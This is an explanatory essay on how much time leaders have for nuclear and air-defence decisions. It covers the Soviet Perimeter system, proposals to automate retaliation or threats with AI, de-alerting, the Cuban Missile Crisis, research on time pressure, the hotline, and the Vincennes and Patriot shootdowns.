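Sources disagree about how much people could still decide once Perimeter was on. Blair describes a small team that carried out certain mechanical procedures while machines did the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations says Soviet planners considered full automation but left the decision to a few duty officers deep underground. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three officers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

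If the officers could refuse to launch, Perimeter kept a human in the loop. If they only operated the equipment, the last human decision was the general staff's choice to switch it on. Even officers with a right to refuse would have had little basis for refusing, because they would have been cut off from Moscow and their instruments would have indicated nuclear explosions overhead.

The best argument for Perimeter is that it let leaders wait. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, no nuclear explosions would follow, and the general staff could switch the system off. If it was real, the Soviet Union would retaliate even if the leader was dead. The faults that put false missiles on American screens in 1979 and 1980 could not have met Perimeter's conditions, because they caused no nuclear explosion.

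One event could meet both conditions, which makes them a weaker safeguard than they appear. A single explosion near Moscow, whether an accident or a limited attack, might also cut the general staff's communications. Russia kept the ability to launch quickly even though it had Perimeter. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia still had thousands of warheads ready to fire immediately, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the nuclear briefcase during the Norwegian rocket alarm in 1995.

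The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly deter an American attack. It could still reassure Soviet leaders, who knew about it.

Some Americans want a similar system. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave a president too little time to make a considered decision and send the order. They repeated the case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). A 2019 reply in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, called the idea "a recipe for disaster" and said the proposal overestimated both the threat and what automated systems could do.

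Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, objects to automating US retaliation on practical grounds in ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*. He thinks Russia automated retaliation because it did not trust its people to carry out the order. In his view, the United States trusts its crews and has backup arrangements in case an attack kills the president, so automation would add a large risk for little benefit.

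### Automation as a way to threaten

A country might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a machine could make the threat believable, since it would act regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account. Handing over the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, because the leader gives up the ability to back down.

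Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British respondents with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will automatically launch a nuclear strike if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

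In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share strongly opposed to a NATO strike rose from about 11 to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the first survey's blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the change in support for a strike was no longer statistically significant.

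The third survey covered 117 members of Parliament, who saw both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support a strike when the threat was automated. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, so the drop in support did not come from finding the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have thought automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

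In August 2026, the same researchers presented the argument to a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). They warn that states may be tempted to build such systems for aggression, although the Soviet one was meant for defence. They call this incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it.

There are reasons to doubt that the temptation will be strong. Leaders generally want to keep their options open in a crisis, as Horowitz himself notes, and here they would have to give up the most important one. Political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear threats work except in self-defence. In the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of the public still supported a NATO strike despite the threat.

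Survey respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on, since an opponent could always suspect a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that such doubt could make the threat less effective.

The system in the story would also be much more dangerous than Perimeter, because it would launch as soon as sensors indicated conventional missiles or aircraft, while Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. A false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 could then start a nuclear war before anyone had time to correct it.

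### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making weapons slower to launch, so that nobody can fire them within minutes of a warning. Brown and Lewis list proposals that range from pinning open a safety switch in each missile to covering silos with soil or storing the warheads elsewhere. More drastic changes take longer to reverse.

There is a precedent for lowering alert levels in George H. W. Bush's decision in September 1991 to take all US bombers off day-to-day alert. Missiles have been harder to take off alert. Both George W. Bush and Barack Obama criticised hair-trigger alert as candidates, but their administrations kept the missiles ready to launch. US Strategic Command rejects the phrase "hair-trigger", saying it ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps that a launch requires.

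The main objection is that a crisis could set off a race to put the weapons back on alert. Suppose two rivals have each removed their warheads, and one needs 10 hours to refit them while the other needs 20. If both start together, the faster side finishes 10 hours before the slower one. The slower side therefore has a reason to start at the first sign of trouble. The faster side may take this as preparation for an attack and be tempted to strike before the work is finished. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review gave this danger as a reason to keep missiles on alert.

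The objection is strong if all the weapons come off alert. It is much weaker if each side keeps some submarines at sea that the other cannot find, because refitting its weapons first would not protect either side from retaliation. Similar refitting times and inspections that could detect an early start would also help. But inspections require cooperation, which rivals may withdraw in the kind of crisis that makes inspections useful.

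Brown and Lewis therefore want to change the plans before the hardware. If the plans still require a quick response, slower missiles may only add to the pressure on the president. Under their proposal, the president would order the military to prepare for and practise retaliation over several days instead of prompt retaliation. Some forces could stay on alert, but only to give the president time to confirm the size and origin of an attack.

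### Waiting out an attack

A president can already choose to ride out an attack, which means waiting until the warheads land before deciding how to respond. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* says that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Waiting prevents mistaken retaliation after a false warning, and if the attack is real, the country can still retaliate, mainly with its submarines.

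Firing back would not stop incoming warheads from landing, so waiting does not sacrifice the people beneath them. Waiting could still lead to more deaths if an immediate launch would have destroyed weapons the enemy was holding for a second attack. The president might also die before giving an order, or lose contact with the forces. The safety of riding out an attack therefore depends on how well the line of succession and communications survive it.

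Retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed an intermediate option called "decide under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that, after a warning, the president could order a retaliatory strike for a set time and cancel it if the alarm proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president, the surviving forces would carry out the order.

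The plan removes much of the pressure to launch early, but silence from the president now leads to a nuclear strike. Someone might cause a launch by convincingly faking an attack and then cutting the president's communications. Falcone and colleagues recognise this danger but think the delay would protect against it, since all the normal ways of reaching the forces would still exist after a false attack. Dumbacher doubts that the military will adopt the plan, because it poses problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

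The choice between waiting and a delayed order depends on which failure is more likely. A delayed order is more useful if the president's successors probably could not reach the submarines after an attack. If they almost certainly could, it adds little and creates a new way to launch by mistake.

### Retiring land-based missiles

The United States could also remove much of the reason for a deadline by retiring its silo-based missiles. William Perry, a former defense secretary, argued for this in the *New York Times* in 2016, citing the danger of a launch on a false warning.

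Supporters of land-based missiles point out that the Cold War threat to them was real. The Hudson Institute describes the fear that the Soviet Union could use 2,000 to 3,000 warheads to destroy most of America's 1,050 land-based missiles and still have more than 10,000 warheads left to threaten American cities. At the time, only the land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos in return. Submarine missiles have since become much more accurate, which weakens that argument for keeping missiles in silos.

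A better argument is that submarines may not stay hidden. McGuire told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried" about AI's ability to pick out a submarine from faint signals. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in the same interview that this was not close to happening. Horowitz is also sceptical, because tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and reliable underwater communication. If Vaddi and Horowitz are right, the United States could retire the missiles and still be sure of retaliating. Otherwise, it could end up relying on submarines just as they became easier to find.

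Retirement would not remove the deadline entirely, because an attack could still destroy command posts and kill the president. It would also leave an attacker with far fewer targets on American soil.

### Consulting more people when there is time

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack, even when no missiles are coming. Harry Truman introduced this rule to restrain his generals. Blair, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2018, argued that the launch procedure, built for speed, could also let a president rush commanders into a first strike without good cause.

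A president considering a first strike usually doesn't have to decide within minutes, so there is time to consult others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* describes a 2017 bill that would have required Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but would have left the president sole authority to retaliate. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues for a law requiring deliberation among government agencies.

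A president who believes an enemy is about to launch may want to strike first, and may have only an hour to do it. A law limiting first use would need to say whether that counts as a first strike and whom the president must consult if Congress cannot meet. Allies may also worry that a slower process makes the American promise to defend them less believable. Dumbacher considers limits on first use more achievable than changes to retaliation, but notes that few members of Congress have signed on to the bills.

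### Whether AI would give leaders more time

AI could shorten the steps before a president decides. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch faster could "buy back time" for careful thought. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that AI might also combine intelligence reports more quickly, suggest options and keep track of which targets had already been destroyed. He said even a few minutes would matter.

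Faster analysis could save only two or three minutes. If it cut the warning crews' assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have about twelve minutes to decide instead of ten. If the enemy then introduced a weapon that sensors detected five minutes later than current weapons, the president would have about seven.

Faster conventional war could also cancel the gain in decision time. Horowitz argues that if armies use AI to act more quickly, a government may fear losing before it can make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. That fear could lead it to adopt launch on warning or predelegation as a precaution, even if the war would not move that fast.

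Extra decision time is also less useful if officers cannot check the warning. Falcone and colleagues imagine an American warning officer in 2028 whose new system announces an attack but no longer shows the raw sensor data. The officer has less than two minutes to report and no way to check the warning. In June 1980, officers dismissed a false attack warning partly because they could compare their screens with the sensors. A system that merges all the data into one verdict could make that comparison impossible.

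People may also trust the verdict too much. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. But in a simulator they did believe it, and then reported seeing evidence that had not been there. Real nuclear attacks are also too rare to train warning software on, so its developers would have to rely on simulations. Falcone and colleagues warn that a system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one.

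Warning systems could still use AI. If the software saved two minutes and the rules required staff to spend them checking the original data, the president would get a better warning at the same time as before. Sending the software's assessment on immediately would instead give the president two more minutes to think, but about a warning that nobody had checked.

### Promises to keep humans in control

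The US government's main public commitment, made in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge.

Congress has since addressed this in a defence authorisation act. According to Vaddi in ChinaTalk, the law encourages using AI for tasks such as combining sensor data, but requires human safeguards and positive human actions in carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks this requirement could apply to regional commanders as well as the president. In 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson said the policy of keeping a human in the loop had not changed.

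Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on the issue in government, would not call this an agreement. Each country included the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. The statement is also narrower than American policy, since it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A leader could approve a launch based on an AI warning that nobody had examined without violating the statement.

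## The Cuban Missile Crisis: what thirteen days allowed

The Cuban Missile Crisis began on the morning of 16 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. It ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy had days to choose a response, whereas a president warned of an incoming attack would have minutes. He secretly taped many of his meetings, so historians can follow how he and his advisers used the time.

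### How long the window was

A U-2 spy plane photographed the first missile site on 14 October, but analysts thought construction had probably begun in early September. Agents in Cuba had sent a few accurate reports that month, along with many false ones. The CIA said no U-2 had flown over the island between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly to avoid provoking fire from new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles (JFK Library, *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1962). Detection therefore took about six weeks, much longer than the deliberations that followed.

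How long Kennedy had to decide depended on what he wanted to do. At the first meeting, transcribed in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1962), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any air strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire, since the Soviets might launch them first. That evening the CIA's deputy director estimated that the sites could be fully operational within two weeks, though one missile might be ready much sooner.

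The advisers also needed secrecy, because Khrushchev could hide the missiles or threaten to fire them once he knew the Americans had found them. McNamara doubted that they could keep the news from Congress for more than a week.

### From air strikes to a blockade

On the first morning, Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning a strike on the missiles alone. He had not decided whether to also hit airfields and anti-aircraft sites, or to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested approaching allies and Fidel Castro first. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentioned a naval blockade, but only to accompany an attack.

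McNamara presented the blockade as a separate option that evening. In the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), he describes it as a course between diplomacy and bombing. The United States would stop further offensive weapons from reaching Cuba and keep watching the island from the air. McNamara admitted that the plan had major defects, and the group soon went back to discussing air strikes.

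More options appeared on 17 October. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy in a memo to treat nuclear bases anywhere as negotiable (National Security Archive, *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, 2022). The CIA's director, John McCone, proposed in *Memorandum for Discussion* (1962) giving Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours to start dismantling the missiles before a massive strike.

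On 18 October, analysts reported two more sites, for missiles with a longer range. McNamara's first reaction was to call for faster action, and Rusk now leaned towards a quick strike. But McCone's notes show McNamara having second thoughts during that day's meeting. A strike would kill several hundred Soviet citizens, and Washington could not control how Moscow retaliated. By that night most of the group favoured a blockade, but several changed their minds again when Kennedy questioned them.

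McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued for a strike the next morning after a sleepless night, because a blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. McCone and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon agreed, while Under Secretary of State George Ball said he was wavering. Rusk then split the advisers into two groups, one to plan a blockade and the other a strike. Each group wrote out its plan in detail and had to defend it against the other group's criticism.

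According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, McNamara and others came to accept during the afternoon that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. This probably did the most to settle the argument, because a strike was irreversible and its supporters could accept a blockade as a first step.

Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and ordered preparations for a strike within three days. By then, intelligence officers believed that 16 missiles were operational, so it was too late to meet the condition McNamara had set on the first day, that any strike come before the missiles were operational. Taylor warned that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse each day, but he wanted to see how Khrushchev would react. He announced the blockade on television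 on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine", and it took effect two days later.

### Would a decision in 24 hours have been worse?

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the deliberations throughout the crisis. In his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), he judged that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks".

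Robert Kennedy was not a neutral witness. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces his heroic reputation largely to his own memoir. The memoir presents him as a steady opponent of a surprise attack, and he did compare one to Pearl Harbor. But according to the minutes of 20 October, he also agreed with Taylor that this was the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, before proposing that they try the blockade first. The memoir describes McNamara as the blockade's strongest advocate by 17 October, a day before McCone's notes show McNamara having doubts about a strike.

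The tapes still support Robert Kennedy's main point. If the story had leaked on 16 October, the president would probably have ordered an air strike, because he said he intended to. His advisers knew of 12 launchers, four at each of three sites. Five days later, analysts thought there was equipment for about 40 and had located 36. A strike planned on the first day's information would have missed most of the launchers, although many were unfinished.

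Better information made the strike look less attractive. *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Teaching American History, 1962) records that on 21 October Taylor told Kennedy the Air Force could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. Analysts had located about 30 of the 48 missiles they thought were on the island.

missiles left after the strike = 48 − (0.9 × 30) = 21

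Missiles without working launchers could not have been fired, so the immediate danger would have been smaller than the figure of 21 suggests. But one surviving missile with a launcher and a warhead could have destroyed an American city.

There is also a case for deciding quickly. A strike on 17 October would have faced few operational missiles, if any. Dillon argued that a sudden strike might give the Soviets a chance to back off, while a public confrontation would commit them to retaliate. A quick decision might not have led to quick bombing, because Taylor wanted two or three more days of photographs and the commanders were preparing to strike on Saturday 20 October at the earliest. Kennedy could have changed his mind before then.

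During the crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons meant for use against an invasion, but Americans learned of them only decades later. On 20 October, McCone admitted that the CIA did not know whether any nuclear warheads had reached the island. McNamara and Taylor thought that air strikes would lead to an invasion, so American troops might have landed on beaches within range of nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington knew about.

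It is uncertain whether the Soviets would have used the warheads. Moscow told its commander not to use them without permission, but they had no locks to enforce the order. The officer in charge of them later wrote that "Only madmen could unleash a war" with such weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*.

The advisers did not learn of these weapons in four more days of discussion, but they used the time to develop a plan that was less dangerous if their information was wrong. This is the best argument for Robert Kennedy's view.

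### Decisions in minutes during a long crisis

The people at sea and in the air had much less time than Kennedy. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba failed to reach their commander and, without Moscow's approval, ordered an anti-aircraft crew to shoot down a U-2. The pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, died. Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East the same day, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it.

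Four days earlier, Kennedy had approved a plan to attack the anti-aircraft site responsible if the Soviets or Cubans shot down a U-2. When one was shot down, he held off on the attack. Following the plan would have saved time he did not need and risked starting a war with the Soviet Union. This was the kind of contingency plan Hermann described, and it was useful only because Kennedy could still overrule it.

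By that evening President Kennedy himself had little time left. He expected fighting by Tuesday 30 October, and possibly sooner. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for a Soviet commitment by the next day to remove the missiles from Cuba. He also gave a private assurance about the American missiles in Turkey. Allison's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* describes it as a promise that they would be gone within six months.

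Meanwhile, American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and they dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. With its batteries exhausted, B-59 surfaced that night among American ships and aircraft.

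Accounts differ on what the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, had already done and what he did next. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was also on board, described in 1997 how searchlights, low-flying aircraft and bursts of cannon fire left Savitsky blinded and unable to understand what was happening. He suggested that a captain in that position could have dived and fired, but within a couple of minutes it became clear that the aircraft were not shooting at the submarine. Arkhipov presented the dive as hypothetical and left out his own part in events.

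Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, said that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo before they surfaced, while depth charges were still exploding around them. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, said that Savitsky gave the order after surfacing. In Ketov's account, reported by the National Security Archive, Savitsky panicked on the conning tower and called for a dive and the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

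Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Savitsky probably came close to preparing the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him, but the blocked stairway may have mattered too. Kennedy's thirteen days gave Savitsky and Arkhipov no more time to decide. The best-known version of the story goes beyond what the evidence can establish. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that the archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said at a 2002 conference that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

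### What experiments on time pressure have found

Experiments generally find that people examine less information when they have to hurry. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked people to choose among gambles while a computer tracked which figures they looked at. With 25 seconds, participants mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, many also switched to comparing the gambles on one feature at a time. This was often sensible, because a simple rule that covers every option can beat a thorough method that runs out of time.

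How much time pressure reduces accuracy depends on skill. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared games at normal speed with blitz games, which allow about six seconds a move. By Klein's later account, blunders rose from about 11 to 25 per cent of moves among the weaker players, but only from about 7 to 8 per cent among masters. Masters recognise good moves from thousands of earlier games, but no president has comparable experience of nuclear crises.

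Studies disagree about how time pressure affects risk-taking, so it is unsafe to assume that a hurried leader will be more reckless. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, had more than 1,700 people in three countries make financial choices either within seven seconds or after a compulsory wait. Those in a hurry took more risks to avoid losses and somewhat fewer to pursue gains. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, found instead that time pressure made people more cautious about losses.

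Fear can narrow people's thinking even without a deadline. In *Decision Making Under Stress*, Keinan (1987) gave 101 students multiple-choice problems with no time limit and told some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before looking at all the options. Kennedy's advisers had days, but Robert Kennedy recalled that some of them seemed to lose their judgement and stability under the strain.

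These experiments are only a rough guide to how leaders behave. They compare time limits of seconds with slightly longer ones. The participants mostly decided alone, for small stakes, while leaders have staff who can search for options and challenge mistakes. The finding that people consider fewer options probably carries over best, because it matches Charles Hermann's expectations and the first day's tapes. The experiments cannot show how much safer a decision becomes when a president has six days instead of one.

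### When extra time does not help

The Bay of Pigs invasion had already shown Kennedy's government that time alone is not enough. The government had about three months to consider the plan to land Cuban exiles there in April 1961, and the invasion failed within days. Robert Kennedy recalled that top officials were virtually unanimous and that no opponent spoke up. In October 1962, the advisers disagreed from the start, and the president stayed away from some meetings so that they would argue more freely.

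Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about 60 people in ten groups, with liberals meeting in Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives in Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, most groups held more extreme views, even when members answered privately, and disagreed less among themselves.

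Extra time also lets governments prepare for war. More than five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and Britain's entry into the First World War. Austria-Hungary spent much of that time preparing an ultimatum, then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. In Cuba, the Soviets used the days of American deliberation to ready more missiles. The Joint Chiefs had the same time to reconsider as everyone else but never stopped supporting a large air strike.

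### The hotline

Slow messages used up much of the time available in 1962. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which offered a way out of the crisis, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy sent its coded telegrams to Moscow through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. On 28 October, Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his agreement to remove the missiles, partly because the usual channels were too slow.

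The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The hotline's two teleprinter circuits carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate carefully and think before answering. According to the Department of State's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy had removed the word "miscalculate" from a letter to Khrushchev, who had misunderstood its Russian translation at their 1961 meeting in Vienna.

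The hotline would have been very useful in 1962. If a message took 12 hours to arrive, a question and its answer took a full day. With drafting, translation and transmission cut to a total of one hour per message, the leaders could have exchanged several messages before Kennedy's advisers expected fighting to begin.

Faster messages can worsen a crisis as well as calm it, since an angry leader can also send a threat sooner. Khrushchev's tougher second message arrived on 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the first. A hotline might have let the two leaders settle on the first offer, or left them less time to calm down.

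Later agreements dealt with accidents and false alarms. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once if an unexplained nuclear incident occurred or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. They also agreed to add satellite links to the hotline. A protocol signed in 1976 covered NUCFLASH messages, named after the American military's code word for a nuclear incident that could lead to war. The protocol apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

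All these arrangements help governments ask a question and get an answer faster, but they do not give anyone more time before a missile lands. During the rocket-body alarm of October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to report a missile from a submarine off Oregon. He later told his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Moscow would have needed most of that time just to find out whether one of its submarines had fired.

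## Air defence and AI-assisted targeting: approval in seconds

Air defence crews often have less time than a president facing a nuclear warning. They must decide whether an object on a radar screen is a missile, an enemy aircraft or a passenger jet, and a mistake either way can kill people. Since the 1980s, their computers have been able to fire without their approval. More recently, armed forces have begun using AI to help choose targets for their own attacks. The time pressure in those attacks often comes from the number of targets they want to hit rather than from the enemy's actions.

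### Windows set by an incoming missile

A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon for most of its flight. A radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 27.6 km away. At 300 metres per second, a typical speed for a subsonic missile, it arrives a minute and a half later.

27,600 m ÷ 300 m/s = 92 seconds

The crew's decision window is even shorter, because their interceptor needs time to launch and meet the missile at a safe distance. A missile three times as fast would leave them 31 seconds in total. Ballistic missiles fly high and give more warning. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight times of two Iraqi types at six to seven minutes for one and three to four minutes for the other.

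The US Navy's Aegis system combines a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and its crews can choose how much to automate. In the manual and semi-automatic settings, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic setting, auto-special, the system fires at anything that meets criteria the crew has entered, such as speed, height and direction, unless somebody stops it.

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, has two modes, as the psychologist John Hawley explains in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator must order each launch, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires by itself unless an operator on the loop stops it. If ten missiles arrived within a minute, an operator approving each launch would have six seconds per missile, so the automatic mode may be the only one that works against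 a large attack.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire; the ship's Aegis combat system was not in automatic mode.

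The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes 3 minutes and 45 seconds in which one team in the ship's command centre worked frantically to sink the gunboats. Rogers therefore had less than four minutes to judge the aircraft while directing a gun battle. He also had in mind the May 1987 attack on the frigate Stark, in which two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew never fired at the missiles.

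Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). His findings contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts of the airliner's speed, height and route. The signal in the last row comes from ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a history by an association of American diplomats.

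| | First official account | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | Military | Civilian |

Fogarty found the correct data in the ship's recordings, but the crew had made mistakes in reading it and reporting it to the captain. An operator reported a signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still reading signals from the airport, where military aircraft also operated. Another crew member then called out that the plane was descending. The displays showed height as a number, so he had to compare several readings to know whether the plane was climbing or descending. Fogarty's report called these mistakes "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people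 under stress unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expect.

The crew tried to check by radioing warnings, some of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, but got no answer. Rogers had planned to fire when the plane was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10, which gave him roughly another minute and a half at the airliner's speed. The extra time did not help him, because the reports he was getting were wrong. Meanwhile, the captain of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, had concluded that the same aircraft was not a threat.

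Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He disciplined nobody, and his letter approving the report withdrew an administrative censure issued by a lower headquarters. Better displays were a sensible remedy, since a screen that shows a plane is climbing takes no longer to read than a misleading one. But they could not give a captain more time or stop him from expecting an attack.

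### Patriot and the shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The computers had misclassified the aircraft, and the crews did not correct the error.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, reported by The Register (2004), the Tornado's identification system had failed, and Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was flying. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and if the classification was correct, the missile was heading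 for their own radar.

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had apparently classified White's plane as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the environment where Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. If the three misidentified aircraft were the only mistakes, the system was wrong about one sortie in nearly 14,000. Yet 3 of its 12 apparent threats were friendly aircraft, because real threats were so rare. Most nuclear alarms are false for the same reason. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's record of shooting down friendly aircraft unacceptable. It put the rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches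 two aircraft out of eleven targets.

The crews had reasons to trust the machine. MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that "the operating protocol was largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust it. An army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained for 12 years mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened. This is some of the clearest evidence of automation bias in military use, though an inquiry cannot separate the effects of that bias from those of poor training and a one-minute deadline.

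The MIT slides ask why crews would leave a faulty system on automatic, and offer a partial answer. Failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose the figures are 1,000 and 10, and *p* is the chance that the target really is a missile. Firing then costs fewer lives on average whenever

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10, or *p* > about 1%

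A crew that could learn nothing more would be right to fire even at a doubtful target, but this depends on which threat the computer reports. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles, but its air force, which would have had to launch any anti-radiation missile, did not fly at all during the invasion. The chance that the Tornado was an anti-radiation missile may well have been below 1 per cent. Such a missile hitting a single radar would also have killed fewer people than a ballistic missile. Different rules for the two threats would have protected the Tornado without slowing the defence against ballistic missiles.

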